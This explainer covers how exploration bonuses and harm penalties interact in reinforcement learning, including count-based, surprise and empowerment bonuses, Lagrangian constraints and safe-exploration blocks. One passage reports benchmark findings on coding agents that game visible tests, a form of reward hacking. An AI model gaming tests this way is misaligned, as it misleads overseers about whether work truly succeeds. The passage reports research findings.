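# Exploration bonuses and harm penalties in reinforcement learning: how they interact as agents grow more capable

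## The three parts of the reward: task, bonus and penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers often add two terms to the reward for the task. An intrinsic bonus, or exploration bonus, rewards the agent for reaching something new, surprising or controllable. A harm penalty subtracts reward when the agent does something the designers have marked as harmful. The two terms conflict where the unexplored part of an environment is also the dangerous part. It is not yet known whether this conflict gets worse as agents become more capable, and few experiments test this directly.

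### How an agent learns

At each time step the environment is in some state (the position of a robot, the screen of a game) and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions given the state. Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, and in tasks without a fixed end a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives:

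return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Murphy (2025) gives a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. Three squares stand in a column with an exit at each end, and the only reward is 1 for leaving by the bottom exit. With a discount factor of γ = 0, only the next step counts, so moving down has value only from the bottom square. With γ = 1, moving up or down from the middle square is worth the same, because the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the bottom square, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the top, so the agent takes the shortest route to the bottom exit.

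The discount also applies to harm penalties. A penalty that arrives 50 steps after the action that caused it is discounted to about 0.5 per cent of its full value at γ = 0.9, and to about 60 per cent at γ = 0.99.

### Why designers add a bonus

An agent usually starts with no information about its task. If it sticks to the best actions it has found, it may never find better ones, but if it keeps trying new ones, it gives up reward it could have had. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. The simplest way to handle it is to take a random action a small fraction of the time.

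Random exploration works tolerably well when rewards are dense, meaning that nearly every action brings some feedback, but fails when they are sparse. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent moves between rooms and earns a reward only when it finds an object or reaches a room's exit. If a reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four choices each time, a random player reaches it about once in a trillion attempts. Random exploration can also be unsafe because the agent can pick the same unsafe action repeatedly, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) notes.

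The intrinsic bonus gives the agent feedback between task rewards. In one common version, it is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state, and it shrinks with repetition. The usual method, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), multiplies the bonus by a weight β and adds it to the task reward at every step. But a high bonus does not guarantee useful learning. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment where the policies that maximise several standard bonuses pass up the most informative experience.

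Aubret and colleagues distinguish the task reward, which comes from a fixed function of the environment, from the bonus, which depends on what the agent has already experienced. The same state can therefore earn a large bonus at one time and almost none later. A harm penalty is normally a fixed function of the environment, like the task reward.

### Why harm gets its own number

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for specifying the task and its dangers separately, though one reward function could in principle cover both. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, puts simulated robots in cluttered rooms. At each step it returns a reward for progress on the task and a cost, which by default is 1 if the robot did something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking a vase, and 0 otherwise. Because the cost is separate, researchers can measure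 how much harm an agent did regardless of its score. A cost function may also be reusable across tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

Ray and colleagues also report the main objection, that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it leaves out a kind of harm, the agent gets no penalty for it, and the separation has only moved the problem of specifying what people want. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can also learn costs. That seems right, but a learned cost function can also leave out harms.

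Putting the three parts together gives the summed reward:

r = r_task + β·r_bonus − λ·c

Here r_task is the reward for the job, r_bonus is the intrinsic bonus, and c is the cost, which measures harm at each step. The bonus weight β sets how much a unit of novelty or control adds to the total, and the penalty weight λ sets how much a unit of harm subtracts. Because the sum is linear, enough of one part makes up for another. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, ten units of bonus cancel one unit of harm. Multiplying the whole expression by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between the terms matter. Raising the task reward tenfold without changing λ makes the penalty a tenth as large relative to the task reward.

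*Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) combines all three terms in a robot's reward. The robot earns 1 for reaching its target and a fraction δ whenever it gets some distance from all its earlier positions, and it loses the same δ for a collision. The reward also includes a small extra term. Without the exploration bonus, the robot spun in place, which avoided collisions. But because the bonus and the penalty are both δ, one new position offsets exactly one collision, whatever the value of δ.

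*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ties the bonus and the penalty together even more closely. One of its bonuses rewards the robot for surprise about the impact penalty itself, but only when that penalty is above zero. This is meant to help the robot learn cautiously what a hard impact is, but the robot can earn the bonus only by making some impact.

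### Penalties, constraints and blocks

When the task reward, bonus and penalty are added together, an agent can make up for harm penalties by earning more reward elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, illustrates this weakness with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. An exploration bonus gives the car a second source of reward that can offset the fines.

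A constraint fixes the outcome instead of the price. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training looks for the best driving that stays within it. Formally, the agent maximises its expected return subject to the condition that

expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. A common way of solving this constrained problem is to turn λ into a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training raises while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers when there is room to spare. Once the constraint holds, a larger bonus cannot buy harm beyond d, though it can still change how the agent uses the harm it is allowed. Before that point the agent is learning from a weighted sum much like the old one, and a bonus can outbid the penalty until λ catches up. The limit also applies to an average, so a few very bad episodes can hide among many clean ones.

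Even a carefully chosen fixed λ can fail to give the best result allowed under a limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with an example in which a single number x runs from 0 to π/2, the loss to minimise is cos x, and the quantity to limit is sin x. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted answer is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. If the limit is replaced with a fixed weight k, so that the goal is to minimise cos x + k·sin x, no value of k gives this answer. When k is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, and when k is above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0.

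That is a toy problem with one variable, not a learning agent. In convex problems, the right fixed weight does make the constrained solution a minimum of the weighted sum. But somebody has to find that weight, and each guess can take a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues describe a case that took seven training runs, where the goal was to limit how many of a neural network's parameters stay active. They accept penalties for soft preferences but object to using them for requirements that nobody meant to trade off, because a penalty trades them off anyway and lowering its weight can pass for routine tuning.

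A block stops the action itself. A simple example is a barrier around a factory robot, or a switch that stops it when a person comes near. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a more refined version, an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious fallback policy that the designers have reason to think is safe. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and the fallback then takes over. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback acts instead. Intrinsic rewards still drive exploration when the algorithm plans with a learned model of the world, but it never subtracts cost from reward, so no bonus, however large, can make it allow a forbidden action. The block depends on the estimate, so an action that the system wrongly predicts to be safe still goes through.

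### Harm during training and harm afterwards

An agent can do harm both while it learns and when its finished policy is in use. Harm during learning usually matters little in a simulator, but it may matter more than later harm when a robot learns among people. Wendl and colleagues account for this in their problem statement, which allows poor performance in early episodes but requires the agent to stay within the cost limit in every episode.

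*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) notes that a number of constrained methods reach a nearly acceptable policy but break the constraints during training. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the proposed method, which plans with a learned model of the environment, broke a speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes on a simulated runner. The methods it was compared with broke the limit far more often, regardless of how safe their final policies were.

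Ray and colleagues record three numbers: the return, the cost per episode, and the average cost per step over the whole of training. Across 18 environments, they compared PPO, a standard algorithm, with a version that adds a Lagrange multiplier. Relative to plain PPO, the Lagrangian version ended with 2.6% of the constraint violation and 24.5% of the training cost, but only 24% of the return. The violation and training cost figures are not strictly comparable, since violation counts only the cost above the limit and training cost counts all of it. Still, the Lagrangian version did about a quarter as much harm as plain PPO during training, even though it had almost eliminated the excess cost by the end. None of these runs used an intrinsic bonus.

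A remedy that acts only on the finished policy does not prevent harm during training. In *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of simulated tutoring systems, a filter applied only at evaluation left training unchanged, and the agent settled on exploiting its reward and broke the constraints in nearly every episode. Similarly, letting the bonus weight decay over time, an option described in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removes the bonus from the final objective but cannot undo harm done while the weight was high.

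### Four ways of being more capable

"More capable" covers at least four changes, and there is no reason to expect them all to push the same way.

A better optimiser finds policies that score higher on the same reward. If the highest-scoring policy is safe, much of a weak agent's harm comes from lack of skill and goes away as the agent improves. But a more capable agent will find a harmful policy sooner if that policy scores highest because its bonus outweighs the harm penalty.

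As an agent gains experience, a bonus for rarely visited states shrinks while the penalty λ·c stays the same, so in familiar states the balance should shift towards the penalty. Some bonuses do not shrink this way. The balance can also shift back when the agent becomes able to reach more states and take more actions. For example, a robot that learns to open doors can earn the full bonus by visiting new rooms. It can also break new things, some of which the cost function may not record, but it may have safer routes too.

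An agent that plans further ahead takes more distant penalties and bonuses into account. Experimenters can overlook that raising the discount factor γ changes the problem, by giving later rewards more weight, while searching further ahead with γ fixed makes the agent better at the same problem.

Results from language-model agents suggest that it matters whether "capable" means generally able or trained to optimise harder for reward, although they concern reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose), not harm penalties. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests to pass, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, indicating less hacking. The gaps were larger on longer tasks, growing at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase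 in code size, though with a lot of scatter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in R1-Zero, which had reinforcement-learning post-training.

An experiment could answer this question by fixing the task reward, the rule for computing the bonus, the cost function, β and λ, then increasing one kind of capability while changing the others as little as possible. It would measure whether c, unweighted, rises or falls, both over the whole of training and in the finished policy. It would also need a second set of runs with β = 0, since a more capable agent might do more harm simply because it can do more. Only the difference between the two sets shows what the bonus contributed.

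## Bonuses for novelty and surprise

The more slowly an exploration bonus shrinks, the longer it can offset a fixed harm penalty. Novelty bonuses are based on how often the agent has visited a state, and they usually shrink on a known schedule. Surprise bonuses are based on prediction errors, some of which never go away, so these bonuses can persist.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus keeps a tally N of how many times the agent has taken an action in a given state, and adds to the reward

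β/√N

With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after 1 visit, 0.5 after 4 and 0.1 after 100. The square root comes from statistics, where the margin of error on an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore reflects how unsure the agent still is about an action's results. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trace this bonus to a 2008 algorithm with a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. They also cite a proof that a bonus of β/N, which shrinks faster, cannot give such a guarantee. Because the square-root bonus shrinks more slowly, it can conflict with a harm penalty for longer. A bonus of 1/N falls to the level of a 0.1 penalty after 10 visits, while a bonus of 1/√N takes 100.

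Plain tallies are of little use when the agent sees images. A video-game screen almost never repeats exactly, so nearly every tally is zero and every screen looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a pseudo-count, which they extract from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens so far. The calculation has three steps:

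1. Read off the probability ρ that the model gives to the current screen.
2. Let the model learn from this one appearance of the screen, and read off the new probability ρ′.
3. Find the count N̂ and the total n̂ that would explain both numbers if the model were simply counting, so that ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If training the model once more on a screen raises the probability it assigns to that screen from 0.01 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to about 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10, because one more screen changes the model less when it has already trained on many similar ones.

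Bellemare and colleagues checked this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings, though it stayed well below it. They then trained agents on five hard games with a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1, so most of it is gone after a single visit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents scored close to zero, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames.

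The method depends on how the density model learns. If seeing a screen lowers the probability the model gives it, the pseudo-count is negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used the neural network PixelCNN as its density model, notes that the theory also needs the model's learning rate to fall over time. If the rate stays fixed, the bonus for a screen the agent keeps seeing eventually stops shrinking. For example, if each update moves the model 1% of the way towards predicting only the latest screen, a screen that takes up a tenth of the agent's time has a pseudo-count of about 10, however long training lasts.

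### Rewarding prediction errors

To compute a prediction-error bonus, the agent trains a forward model to predict its next observation from its current observation and action. The bonus is the size of the model's error, so the agent needs no count. The most obvious version predicts the pixels of the next image. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) object to this version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, using the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves, even though they are irrelevant to anything it does.

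Their remedy was to predict a summary of the image. A second network, the inverse model, looks at the observations before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. To do this it has to keep track of what the agent's actions change, and it gains nothing by keeping track of leaves. The forward model then predicts the inverse model's internal features φ, and the bonus is

(η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

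where s′ is the next state, φ̂ is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. In a maze built from the game *Doom*, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with learned features still reached a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels struggled. The noise in this test did not depend on anything the agent did, which turned out to matter.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the forward model altogether. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes, so it turns each observation x into a fixed but meaningless list of numbers. Training adjusts the predictor network f̂ to reproduce that list on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared error

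‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The prediction error is small for observations like those in the network's training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. The bonus therefore behaves much like one based on visit counts. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents without a bonus and 4,753 for humans.

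Two details of the method matter when there is also a harm penalty. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary, which keeps its scale similar across games and over time. But the divisor changes during training, so the amount of surprise needed to offset a given harm changes too, even with β and λ fixed. They also consider the objection that a good enough training method might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, and that the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never been. In their digit test, standard training did not generalise this far.

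### Four causes of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the right answer.
- Training has failed to find the best predictor available.

Prediction error is a reason to explore only when it comes from a lack of examples, since that is the only cause that further visits remove. For a fair coin toss, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A count-based bonus of 1/√N for tossing the same coin falls below 0.25 after 16 tosses and keeps falling. More visits also do little for a predictor that is too simple or lacks the information that determines the outcome. Error caused by poor training calls for better training, which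 doesn't require further exploration.

But the agent observes only the total error. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point using the standard decomposition of squared error into noise, bias and variance. A curious agent should look for high variance, which more data would reduce, but a large total error can come entirely from noise or bias.

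Random network distillation avoids two of the four causes of prediction error. The target network always gives the same output for the same input, so its output isn't random, and the designers can choose a predictor able to represent it. Both causes can affect a forward model. Better training and a larger network would reduce errors from a poor model, but not errors from chance. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes this limit for a bonus of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find. A more capable learner still has this problem, and may settle on the random transitions sooner because fewer other errors compete with them.

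### The noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent watches a television showing static. Each frame is unpredictable, so the agent keeps receiving bonuses and has no reason to leave.

The same thing happened in a game without a television. Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with a forward-model bonus, keeping the rest of the method the same. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, with an average score of 400. The researchers had set the game to randomly repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Near the boundary between the rooms, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across, however much it practised. A little randomness in the controls was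 enough to cause this behaviour, provided the agent could return to the place where the randomness had the largest effect. They saw similar behaviour in two other games, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

The large-scale study tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with the features that Pathak and colleagues had designed to ignore irrelevant noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the latter fail when the agent controls the television, because its actions then affect the picture. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

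Counting visits protects against a television with, say, ten channels, because the agent soon exhausts the bonus for each one. But if the television shows fresh static, every frame is a new state, and Pathak and colleagues note that count-based bonuses can then fail in the same way. Random network distillation has a similar weakness because, although its target is a fixed function of the screen, the screen may always be new.

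### Fixes now in use

These results date from 2016 to 2021, and their bonuses now serve mostly as baselines. The 2025 paper *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still calls robust exploration despite such noise an open problem. Current methods try to separate errors that more data would reduce from errors that it would not.

One approach subtracts the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network to predict both the next observation and how far off that prediction would be on account of chance, and paid a bonus only for the excess:

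squared error − η·(predicted variance)

With η = 1 and a well-trained network, the bonus for a coin toss averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In small grid worlds with a television that responded to the agent's actions, this agent explored widely, while an ordinary prediction-error agent did not. The correction depends on an accurate variance estimate. If the network overestimates the noise in an unfamiliar place, it removes the bonus even though the agent has something to learn there.

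Another approach rewards improvement in the forward model's predictions. The idea goes back to 1991, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a practical way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* measures it with a second network that estimates how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the estimated old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches static, the two errors are about equal, so the bonus is close to zero even if both errors are large. The method explored more of a 3D maze than the bonuses it was compared with and earned more task reward in Atari games.

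A third family of methods trains several forward models on the same data and pays for their disagreement. The models disagree about places with little data, because each has filled the gap in its own way. With enough data on a coin toss, they all converge on 0.5 and the disagreement disappears, although the error of each remains. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, refine this for agents that plan short routes in a learned model of the world. Their bonus for each planned step is

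log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

so a route that would settle the same question five times earns little for the last four. They compared it with six other bonuses in grid worlds with a television that responded to the agent's actions. The methods without an ensemble, random network distillation among them, fell to almost no successes, while the new bonus and an older ensemble method called Plan2Explore kept succeeding throughout training. Without the television, the ranking was less clear. On one of the three grid tasks, a bonus for visiting varied states had about twice as many successes as the new one. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds its bonus from an ensemble.

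Disagreement is a practical stand-in for information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about how the environment works. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that an information-gain bonus falls to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain of the environment's dynamics and rewards. This helps an agent with a harm penalty, because eventually only the task reward competes with the penalty. But the proof applies only after the agent has learned. The agent still gets the full bonus for visiting a dangerous place it knows nothing about, and none of these fixes accounts for harm.

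### The alarm environment

A bonus can also point the wrong way when nothing is wrong with the agent's learning. Viteri and colleagues show this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent chooses between two modes and cannot switch later:

- Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring. After that the display stays blank.
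- Play keeps the display on. Each time it updates, the agent's choice of button sets a digit and a fair coin toss sets a colour.

The agent can observe the alarm itself in both modes. It also knows from the start exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

Viteri and colleagues define better exploration without reference to any bonus. One way of acting is better than another if its record could stand in for the other's, whichever possible world the agent is in, but not the reverse. Inspection is better than play by this definition. An agent that has inspected can invent a display record by tossing its own coins, and copy the alarm record it already has. An agent that has played cannot recover the answer it skipped, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never. In the worst case the agent can do no better than guess, with an error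 of one half.

Three standard kinds of bonus nevertheless favour play.

A count-based bonus is larger in play mode because the active display shows more variety. Each observation is one of four kinds and earns a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier observations of that kind. The first n bonuses for a single kind add up to about 2√n. After inspection, almost every observation is a zero, so the total over H steps is about 2√H. In play mode, about half the observations are display readings of other kinds, and the agent can collect at least about 2.8√H by spreading its observations across kinds. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection when the horizon is 64 steps or more.

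A surprise bonus favours play for the same reason that it keeps a curious agent watching static. Viteri and colleagues use the bonus −log₂ p, computed with correct forecasts. At startup, each choice yields two bits of surprise. After that, an active display adds one bit each time its colour updates, while a blank display adds none. Every optimal policy therefore skips inspection, for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Making the agent more patient does not change this, because an agent that gives more weight to the future also gives more weight to the surprise from future coin tosses.

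Empowerment, a measure of how much influence the agent's actions have on what it later observes, gives the same answer. In play mode, the choice of button determines the digit, which is worth one bit whenever the measured observation comes from the display. No action affects the alarm or a blank display, so those observations are worth nothing. If s is the probability that a policy inspects at the start, its long-run average is

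(1 − s)/2 bits per step

which is highest when the agent never inspects.

Viteri and colleagues work out the highest-scoring policies mathematically, without training an agent, so the failure does not come from too little data, a weak network or a poor search. A clumsy learner might inspect by accident, but a perfect optimiser of any of these three objectives never does. An agent that is more capable, in the sense of optimising better, makes the uninformative choice more reliably, and only a different objective changes this. The alarm case therefore differs from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a better bonus of the same general type got the agent out of the two rooms.

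This example, built to expose the problem, does not show how often real environments offer a similar choice. An agent that trains over many restarts might also have learned from inspection along the way, even if its final policy skips it. The environment contains no harm penalty, but in a version where the alarm warns of a hazard, an agent trained on one of these bonuses would give up the one reading from which it could learn whether the hazard was coming.

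### When the bonus does favour the informative choice

Viteri and colleagues also find bonuses that lead the agent to choose inspection. These reward changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. The information reward measures the change as information gain, in bits. The Brier reward is the sum of the squared changes in the probability the agent gives each world. A coin toss with known odds changes none of those probabilities, so both rewards are zero. In the alarm example, both rewards favour inspection for any finite number of steps and any discount factor below 1.

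They also prove that if one policy explores strictly better than another, it earns a higher total under both the information and Brier rewards. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, that the agent initially gives each a positive probability, and that rewards are summed over time without discounting. The result holds even if no policy can identify the true world.

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many possible worlds, as in the alarm example, where the alarm might ring after any number of steps. Without discounting or a time limit, every policy gains a total of two bits of information, whether or not it inspects. An agent that only waits will hear the alarm if it rings, and the longer the silence lasts, the less probability the agent gives to a later alarm. Its uncertainty disappears on average, though it can never rule out a late alarm. The guarantee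 still holds for some infinite sets of worlds, under further conditions on the set and on the agent's starting beliefs.

A reward for changes in belief can still favor learning less, depending on how it measures the change. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. With the information or Brier reward, the agent chooses to learn all four. With a reward based on Hellinger or absolute distance, it chooses the three, because under these measures several small changes add up to more than one large change.

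The guarantee assumes a known list of possible worlds and exact probabilities for each, whereas the ensemble methods now in use rely on a handful of networks that may all be wrong in the same way. An ensemble bonus should lead the agent to inspect if the networks disagree about whether the alarm will ring, but Viteri and colleagues did not test one. They also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration for any set of worlds with finitely many actions and observations, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a small planning study on 22 sets of worlds, a simplified version of the score beat the Brier reward on 18, tied on two and did worse on two.

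## Bonuses for control over the environment

An empowerment bonus rewards the agent for being able to control what happens next. Unlike most novelty bonuses, it need not fade with experience. The agent gets as large a bonus for being in a room with many exits on the thousandth visit as on the first, so a harm penalty may have to compete with the bonus for as long as the agent runs.

### Measuring control in bits

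Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the environment as a communication channel: the agent sends a message by choosing actions and receives it through its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that a sequence of actions can carry into a later observation:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the sequence of actions, O is the later observation, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. The mutual information I is the difference between two entropies:

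I(A; O | s) = H(O | s) − H(O | A, s)

The first entropy is high when many different outcomes can occur, and the second is high when the outcome stays uncertain even given the actions. The agent therefore needs outcomes that are both varied and under its control.

Take a robot on a grid that can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. Its empowerment over one step depends on where it stands:

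- On open floor it can reach four different squares, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- In a corner it can reach two squares or stay put, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.
- At the end of a corridor it can go back or stay put, which gives 1 bit.
- In a pit with no way out, every action has the same result, which gives 0 bits.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent that can reliably choose between N outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment. Unreliable control gives less. Two buttons that each turn on their own light 90% of the time and the other light 10% of the time give about 0.53 bits instead of 1. A television that shows static whatever the agent does gives none, so empowerment avoids the simplest noisy-TV problem. But a remote control with ten familiar channels gives 3.3 bits every time, much as the buttons in the alarm environment kept producing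 a bonus after the agent had nothing left to learn from them.

Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. With two moves on open floor, the robot can reach nine squares, which gives it an empowerment of about 3.17 bits. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. For example, a robot that looks only two steps ahead has no reason to avoid a trap that closes on the fifth step.

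The distribution p(a) is used only to score the state. The agent learns a separate policy for reaching high-scoring states, so it gets full credit for exits it never uses. It may therefore explore very little. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the agent could stay in a small area that offers many states to switch between. Exploration helps when it reveals control the agent did not know it had. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes true empowerment from what the agent believes it has. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks a door is locked underestimates its options until it tries the door.

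### Estimating empowerment in large environments

In small environments, a computer can find the maximum exactly. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess at p(a) and repeatedly shifts probability towards action sequences with more distinctive outcomes. The algorithm has to solve a separate problem for each state. Even with only four possible moves at each of ten steps, each problem has about a million action sequences.

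One approximation trains a neural network q to guess the actions from their outcome. The score for each attempt is

log₂ q(a | o, s) − log₂ p(a | s)

If the agent picks among four actions at random and the network always assigns the correct action a probability of 1, the score is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits. If the outcome gives no clue, the network can do no better than assign each action a probability of ¼, and the score is 0. On average the score never exceeds the true mutual information, so if the network predicts poorly, the score understates the agent's power.

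Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, object that such estimates need a lot of data and are often unstable in training. Their alternative assumes that, from any given state, outcomes depend on actions in a roughly linear way:

o = G(s)·a + noise

A neural network learns the matrix G(s) from experience, and can first compress images into a form where the linear relation holds. The capacity then has a known solution:

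max of ½ Σ log(1 + σᵢpᵢ), subject to Σ pᵢ ≤ P

Each σᵢ describes how strongly one independent combination of actions affects the outcome, pᵢ is the effort spent on it, and P is the total effort available. In the solution, the combinations that affect the outcome most get the most effort.

They tested the method on a pendulum, whose empowerment is highest when it balances upright, because gravity then helps it reach other positions. Of three estimation methods, only theirs consistently kept the pendulum upright, though all three moved a ball to the centre of a box. Agents with the same nominal bonus can therefore behave differently depending on how their designers estimate it.

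### Why the bonus can protect the agent

An agent that dies or gets trapped in a state it cannot leave has zero empowerment, because its actions no longer make any difference. If an agent rewarded for empowerment looks far enough ahead, it therefore has a reason to avoid falls and flat batteries without a separate penalty for each.

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this idea with a ball of radius 1 in a 20 × 20 box. A thick wall divided the box, with two tunnels through it. The middle tunnel was narrower but closer to the goal. The ball could move at most 0.5 units per step in each direction, and its empowerment looked five steps ahead. Halfway along a tunnel 10 units long, it could not get out within that time, so it had few possible futures. The reward was

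1 for reaching the goal + β × empowerment

As the researchers raised β, the agent increasingly preferred the longer, wider route and took more time to arrive. But nothing in this environment could hurt the ball, because if it hit a wall, the simulator moved it back to the surface. The experiment therefore measured a preference for room to manoeuvre, which the researchers interpreted as safety.

With the additive bonus, the best policy can also be to never reach the goal, because the ball earns the bonus at every step and reaching the goal ends the episode. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, staying forever in a state with empowerment E is worth about 20·β·E. If β·E is above 0.05, that is more than the single point for reaching the goal.

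Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, multiply the task reward by empowerment instead of adding the two. They first had to change the definition. If a robot moves through continuous space without any noise, arbitrarily small differences in its actions produce distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment is infinite everywhere. They replaced it with the logarithm of V, the volume of space the robot can reach within a set time without a collision. The reward at each step is

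task reward × log(c·V)

where c is a positive number. The logarithm is positive only when V exceeds 1/c, so a smaller c demands more free space. Speed counts as well as position, since a robot moving fast towards a wall has fewer ways to avoid it. The method estimates V by simulating a sample of possible movements (150 in the drone test, each lasting one second) and discarding the part of the reachable space that leads to collisions. If the time is too long, every movement may end in a collision, and if it is too short, the estimate says little about danger. Daubt and Redder suggest using the time the robot needs to stop from full speed.

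In a maze with a short narrow path and a longer wide one, the agent with the ordinary reward took the narrow path and collided more often. The empowered agent took the wide one. A second experiment compared simulated drones on 100 maps:

| Drone | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 82% | 6.56 s |
| Empowered, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| Empowered, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
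| Empowered, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

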